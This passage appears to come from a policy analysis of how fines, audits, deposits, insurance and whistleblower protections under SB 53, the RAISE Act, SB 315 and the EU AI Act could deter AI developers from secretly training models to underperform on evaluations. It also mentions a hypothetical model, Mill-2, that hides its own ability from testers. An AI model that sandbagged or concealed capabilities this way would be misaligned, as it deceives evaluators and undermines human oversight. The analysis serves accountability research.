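OpenAI also chose its four assessors, and it must approve each staff member Transluce sends. Transluce explains that OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are legitimate concerns, but the company could use the same power to exclude a person it found too persistent. Gujarat's reform assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, which kept factories from influencing them through selection or pay.

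#### Whether the findings change anything

Apollo Research warned in September that embedded evaluations might achieve little if companies did not give the findings much weight in their decisions. Transluce can take a disagreement about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's safety committee, but the terms it published do not give it the power to delay a release or make OpenAI repeat a suspicious test.

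An assessor's main sanction is therefore publicity. It can publish an unfavourable report, or leave and explain why. Leaving would hurt the company if governments and customers paid attention, but the assessor would lose its access, and the company could replace it with a more accommodating one. The company would still meet the accord's December deadline, which only requires it to have hired an auditor.

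## Legal penalties, insurance and money deposits

A fine works like a bond that the developer doesn't have to pay in advance. The honesty condition applies to both, because a developer that breaks its promise loses money if the breach is exposed. How much a fine strengthens a developer's reasons to be honest depends on what triggers it, who has to prove the breach, and how large the fine is.

### What the state laws punish

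California's SB 53 comes close to covering a developer's promise never to train models to underperform on evaluations, though it doesn't mention such a promise. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), bans any "materially false or misleading statement" by a developer about catastrophic risk from its most advanced models or about how it manages that risk. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their published safety frameworks. Only these large companies can be fined, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the fine.

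When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. If it had secretly trained the model to fail tests of weapons knowledge, reporting the low scores as evidence of safety would almost certainly be misleading. The ban doesn't distinguish between public and private statements, so a false answer on METR's checklist might count too. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks of using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, but a false one would still break the law.

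The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It requires a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped human control, or carried out a cyberattack or other serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The law therefore wouldn't cover WordMill's persuasive model or, apparently, a model that only helps human hackers. It also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a developer could lie about a smaller model, however capable, without breaking this rule.

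The law exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Legislators added this exception and cut the maximum fine from $10 million while amending the bill, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The exception would probably protect an honest mistake like Anthropic's first answer to METR about its training, so it lowers the risk of false accusations. But if a model turned out to be more capable than its scores implied, a dishonest developer could also use the exception by claiming that it had tested the model reasonably and missed the ability. To refute this, the state would need evidence of what people did during training, such as code, messages or a witness.

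A developer can also avoid the ban by saying less. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that the rule gives AI companies an incentive not to talk about catastrophic risk. The law requires large developers to summarise their test results but not to state whether anyone lowered those results, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company never to promise that it doesn't train models to underperform.

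But the law also fines large developers that don't follow their own frameworks. If a developer wrote the promise into its framework, breaking the promise would violate the law even if the developer never made a false statement about it. A government or a large customer could ask developers to add the promise now. Some would probably resist, since Anthropic kept its stricter policy separate from the document it wrote to satisfy SB 53.

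New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its ban on false statements, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1421* (2026), has the same good-faith exception as California's. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. They were ten times as high before an amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York's AI office may consider additional reporting requirements, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026). It could perhaps use this power to make every large developer state whether it had silently reduced a dangerous ability.

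Illinois's SB 315 has the same maximum fines as New York's law but also requires annual audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor each year from January 1, 2028. The auditor checks compliance with a section that includes the duty to follow the framework and the ban on false statements. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit and can't make the auditor's pay depend on the result. Neither California nor New York requires such audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

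The audits could raise the chance of detection, which a fine alone doesn't do. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system, and the act doesn't provide for random assignment of auditors or rechecks of their work. The developer can also restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. An auditor might be able to satisfy the act by confirming that the developer had followed its written procedures, without looking at how it trained any model.

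### Larger fines in Europe

The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission decides on the fine itself, without first having to win a lawsuit, after telling the company its preliminary findings and hearing its response. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

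The Commission must find that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. Negligence is usually easier to show than deceit, and it might cover a developer whose careless attempt to remove dangerous knowledge only hid it.

The Commission can also fine a company for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its requests for information. It could presumably ask every leading developer in writing whether anyone had silently lowered a model's evaluation results. It could punish a false answer even if the model never harmed anyone, and a developer couldn't avoid the question by saying nothing.

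The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply with the act. It requires signatories to minimise "under-elicitation", or testing that fails to bring out a model's abilities, and "model deception during model evaluations (e.g. sandbagging)". Their testing must match the effort and skill of the people likely to misuse the model. But the phrase about deception describes Mill-2, which hid its own ability, better than Mill-1, which WordMill trained to fail.

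Developers that sign the code must also describe to the EU AI Office how they trained each model and how this differed from how they trained their other models. They must report all relevant evaluation results, explain how they drew out the model's abilities, and compare scores across versions. A developer that had made a model underperform would have to omit something or lie. But the description of training only has to be "high-level", so an omission would be easy to defend.

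Outsiders have little evidence for judging how much effort developers put into testing. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' practices with the code's standard. Its evidence included details that companies had chosen to report, such as how many attempts a model got at each question.

A developer can also benefit from a low score under the code. It may skip outside evaluation for a particular risk if its model scores no higher than an older model that has been through the process and nothing else suggests that the new model is more dangerous. It may also skip the code's security measures if its model is less capable than one that anybody can download. These exemptions spare honest developers unnecessary work, but a developer that faked a low score could save money and have fewer outsiders examine its model.

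The four laws differ most in the size of the fine and in who checks the developer's statements:

| Law | Maximum fine | Who imposes it | Who checks the developer's statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | A court, if the attorney general sues | Nobody routinely |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | A court, if the attorney general sues | Nobody routinely |
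| Illinois's SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million | A court, if the attorney general sues | An annual auditor from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission, subject to court review | The Commission, which can demand information and access to models |

### What the fines add to the honesty condition

Anthropic's annualised revenue was nearing $20 billion in early 2026. At that rate, it took in $1 million every 26 minutes. The maximum European fine of 3% of annual revenue would cost it $600 million, or about eleven days' revenue.

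In the honesty condition, a fine F raises the largest gain from cheating that a developer would turn down by δpF. With δ = 0.9, the increase is:

| Fine | If detection probability is 0.05 | If detection probability is 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $45,000 | $585,000 |
| $3 million | $135,000 | about $1.8 million |
| $600 million | $27 million | $351 million |

Suppose cheating would let the developer avoid a delay that would cost $100 million, which is less than two days' revenue. A $1 million fine wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain. The maximum European fine would be enough by itself if the chance of detection were at least 19%. If the chance were 5%, the fine would have to be about $2.2 billion, or 11% of turnover.

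A developer could lose more than the table shows. One deception might involve several false statements, each a separate violation. California would still need 600 violations to reach $600 million. SB 53 also leaves other laws in force. The false statements about Davis-Besse, for example, cost FirstEnergy's subsidiary $28 million.

The state laws may do more through investigations than through fines. An attorney general can demand documents that an evaluator could only request, which raises the chance of finding a breach. A court's finding that a company had lied would also be harder to explain away than a suspicious score. Even a $1 million judgment could therefore lose a developer the trust of evaluators and governments, which may be worth far more to it than the money.

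### Why deposits work for coal mines

American coal mining shows what makes a deposit effective. A mine operator must restore the land after mining, and must guarantee the cost of restoration before it starts digging. Regulators held about $10.2 billion in these guarantees in 2017, according to *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office. About three quarters came from surety companies, which charge the operator for the guarantee and must pay for the restoration or do it themselves if the operator fails to restore the land.

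The regulator normally sets the guarantee at the estimated cost of restoring the site without the operator. An operator that leaves the site unrestored therefore loses roughly what it saves. This is enough to deter most operators only because everyone can see whether they have restored the site. If the chance of detection were 5%, the guarantee would have to be about 22 times the saving.

The standards are specific enough for an inspector to check. The operator generally has to return the land to roughly its original shape and show that new vegetation has survived for five years, or ten in drier areas. West Virginia requires at least 500 woody plants per acre on land that is to become forest. Regulators inspect active mines about once a month, with a complete inspection every quarter. At one mine in Tennessee, regulators decided that a regraded slope was too steep and required the operator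 to guarantee another $272,000 for fixing it.

Regulators still sometimes set the amount too low. Operators forfeited more than 450 guarantees between July 2007 and June 2016. Excluding schemes in which operators pool their money, the guarantee covered the required work in about 52% of cases and fell short in about 22%, and regulators had not yet determined the result in the rest. One reason for the shortfalls was water pollution that nobody had expected when regulators set the amount. By the time such pollution appears, the operator may not have the money to deal with it. A hidden ability in an AI model resembles this pollution in that it may come to light long after the regulator has set the deposit.

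### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

Some states let a coal company "self-bond", or promise to pay for the restoration from its own funds. A company could qualify with a history of solvency and, for example, a net worth of at least $10 million. Its self-bonds could not exceed 25% of its tangible net worth in the United States. When federal regulators approved the rules in 1983, they reasoned that some companies were so sound that bankruptcy was unlikely.

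Coal companies' self-bonds, which were only promises to pay, were weakest when the public was most likely to need them. Three of the largest American coal companies had about $2 billion in self-bonds when they filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016. Earth Track's *Self-Bonding in an Era of Coal Bankruptcy* puts the figure at $2.4 billion, out of $3.86 billion nationwide.

In 2015 Wyoming ordered a mine operator to replace its $411 million self-bond because it no longer qualified for one. The operator went bankrupt without doing so. The state let it keep mining without a valid guarantee, because it thought a working company was more likely to restore the land than one that had shut down. In return, the state got a priority claim to $61 million, about 15% of the original sum, if the company was liquidated.

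The operator replaced the self-bond about 17 months after Wyoming's order. By October 2017 the three large companies had all replaced their self-bonds or were expected to, so the public may have avoided a large loss. GAO still recommended that Congress consider ending self-bonding. Another GAO review found that federal rules didn't allow it for other mining, onshore oil and gas, or wind and solar power.

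An AI company's pledge to pay $1 billion if it broke its promise would have the same weakness. If the scandal ruined the company, it might not have the money. Even if it had the money, a government that relied on the company's models might hesitate to collect, as Wyoming hesitated to close a mine. Holding the money outside the company would keep it available, but the government might still hesitate to take it.

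### What a deposit on the promise would need

The developer and the government would have to agree in advance on what counted as a breach. Users often find better ways to draw out a model's abilities, so an honest developer could lose its money if it forfeited the deposit whenever a model proved more capable than its scores suggested. A rule based on the developer's intentions would match the promise better, but a judge might never get enough evidence to apply it.

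The developer's records might provide a more practical test. The developer could forfeit part of the deposit if a training checkpoint was missing, or if the model that evaluators tested and the model on sale had different hashes. An inspector could check both fairly easily. The developer would forfeit the rest only if records or witnesses showed that someone had deliberately lowered a score without disclosing it. Good records would give investigators more to examine, though they wouldn't prove that the developer was honest.

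Whoever judges a breach must not profit from finding one. Dickens and colleagues raised this problem for employers who hold their workers' bonds, and it can also arise with fines. Illinois puts the fines it collects under SB 315 into a fund linked to its attorney general's office. A $3 million fine creates little temptation. For a deposit of several hundred million dollars, it would be safer to have a panel acceptable to both sides decide whether there was a breach, and to send forfeited money somewhere that neither the panel nor the government controls.

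The deposit should also stay in place for several years after a model's release, much as a mine operator's deposit is held until it is clear whether the trees it planted have survived. Otherwise the developer could get its money back before anyone had much chance to discover a breach.

### Insurance and other proposals for AI

Existing proposals would put money at stake in case AI causes harm, but none appears to cover false statements about training. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes one such proposal, a catastrophe bond. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it as collateral, and the developer would pay them a regular return. If AI caused a catastrophe that met an agreed definition, the collateral would be available to cover losses. Regulators could require developers to have a minimum amount of this protection before licensing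 them.

This would avoid the problem with self-bonds, because the money would already be set aside. But the investors, not the developer, would lose it. The developer's main financial reason to be careful would be the return investors demanded, which would probably depend partly on evaluation results. A developer could then save money by making its model look weaker.

Ordinary liability insurance would create the same temptation, but an insurer might also investigate. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes mandatory insurance as an alternative to certifiers that developers choose and pay. An insurer that overlooked a dangerous ability could have to pay for the damage, so it has a stronger reason than a certifier to look closely. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme that may approve up to five such certifiers. Certification would help a company in court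 but not fully protect it. DLA Piper (2026) reports that Virginia is studying a similar idea.

An insurer could also ask a developer to make the promise when applying for cover. Insurers can often refuse to pay a customer who lied about something important on an application, so a developer that lied could lose its cover. This would work much like a bond on the promise, but the insurer probably wouldn't check whether the developer had lied until it received a large claim. If the insurer then refused to pay, the victims might get nothing.

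The market for AI insurance is still small. Google has arranged AI cover for its cloud service with Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re, but Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* describes such tailored arrangements as exceptions.

A catastrophe could cost more than any one developer could pay, which limits how much the threat of liability can deter developers. A proposal in Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make the leading AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage beyond what the responsible company could afford. If that company could pay $100 billion of a $300 billion loss, four rivals sharing the rest equally would owe $50 billion each. The rivals would therefore have a strong reason to check the company's evaluation results beforehand.

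Under all of these proposals, a developer that lies may pay nothing unless its model causes a disaster. If the developer puts the chance of a disaster at 1%, even a $10 billion liability would outweigh the gains from lying only if those gains were no more than about $90 million. A penalty for the lie itself could apply much earlier, if someone discovered the lie.

### Employees who know

The employees who worked on a model are the people most likely to know if its score was lowered. Suppose ten employees know, and each has a 0.5% chance of telling the authorities in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one tells is about 5%. If legal protection and a reward raised each person's chance to 10%, the overall chance would be about 65%, which would strengthen deterrence as much as multiplying every fine by 13.

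Volkswagen's staff kept its fraud secret for more than nine years, which suggests that the chance of any one insider reporting fraud can be very low. If ten people had known throughout and each had a 10% chance of reporting it every year, the chance of nine years' silence would have been less than one in 10,000. If each had a 0.5% chance, the chance of silence would have been about 64%. These figures are only illustrative, because some people learned of the fraud later and colleagues influence one another. But they suggest that AI companies' staff can't be relied on to come forward without help.

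California's SB 53 gives some employees substantial protection. It forbids developers from punishing or silencing employees who reasonably believe that the company has broken the law and report this to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. An employee can therefore report a misleading safety statement without having to show that a disaster is likely. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that employees can also sue over retaliation themselves. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

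SB 53's protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who trained a model to score low might not qualify, though an older California law protects employees more generally. Legislators removed contractors from the bill before passing it. The list of people employees can report to also omits outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo, which might understand the evidence best.

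Illinois has similar rules, but New York's act lacks such protections, according to DLA Piper. California's and Illinois's lists also omit European regulators, even though the European Commission can impose the largest fine.

Neither SB 53 nor SB 315 offers informants a reward. Protection from retaliation may not be enough to persuade an employee who owns shares in the company to report the fraud, because exposing it could make the shares worth much less. The United States already pays informants a share of the money it recovers in some cases of fraud against the government. Small fines also limit how much a government can offer in this way. A 20% share of a $1 million fine would be $200,000, compared with $120 million for a $600 million fine.

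A developer could offer part of its deposit to the first employee to prove that it broke its promise. The offer would cost an honest developer little unless someone fabricated evidence or secretly lowered a score to claim the reward. To reduce that risk, the judge could require documents from the time of training and refuse to pay anyone who started the wrongdoing.
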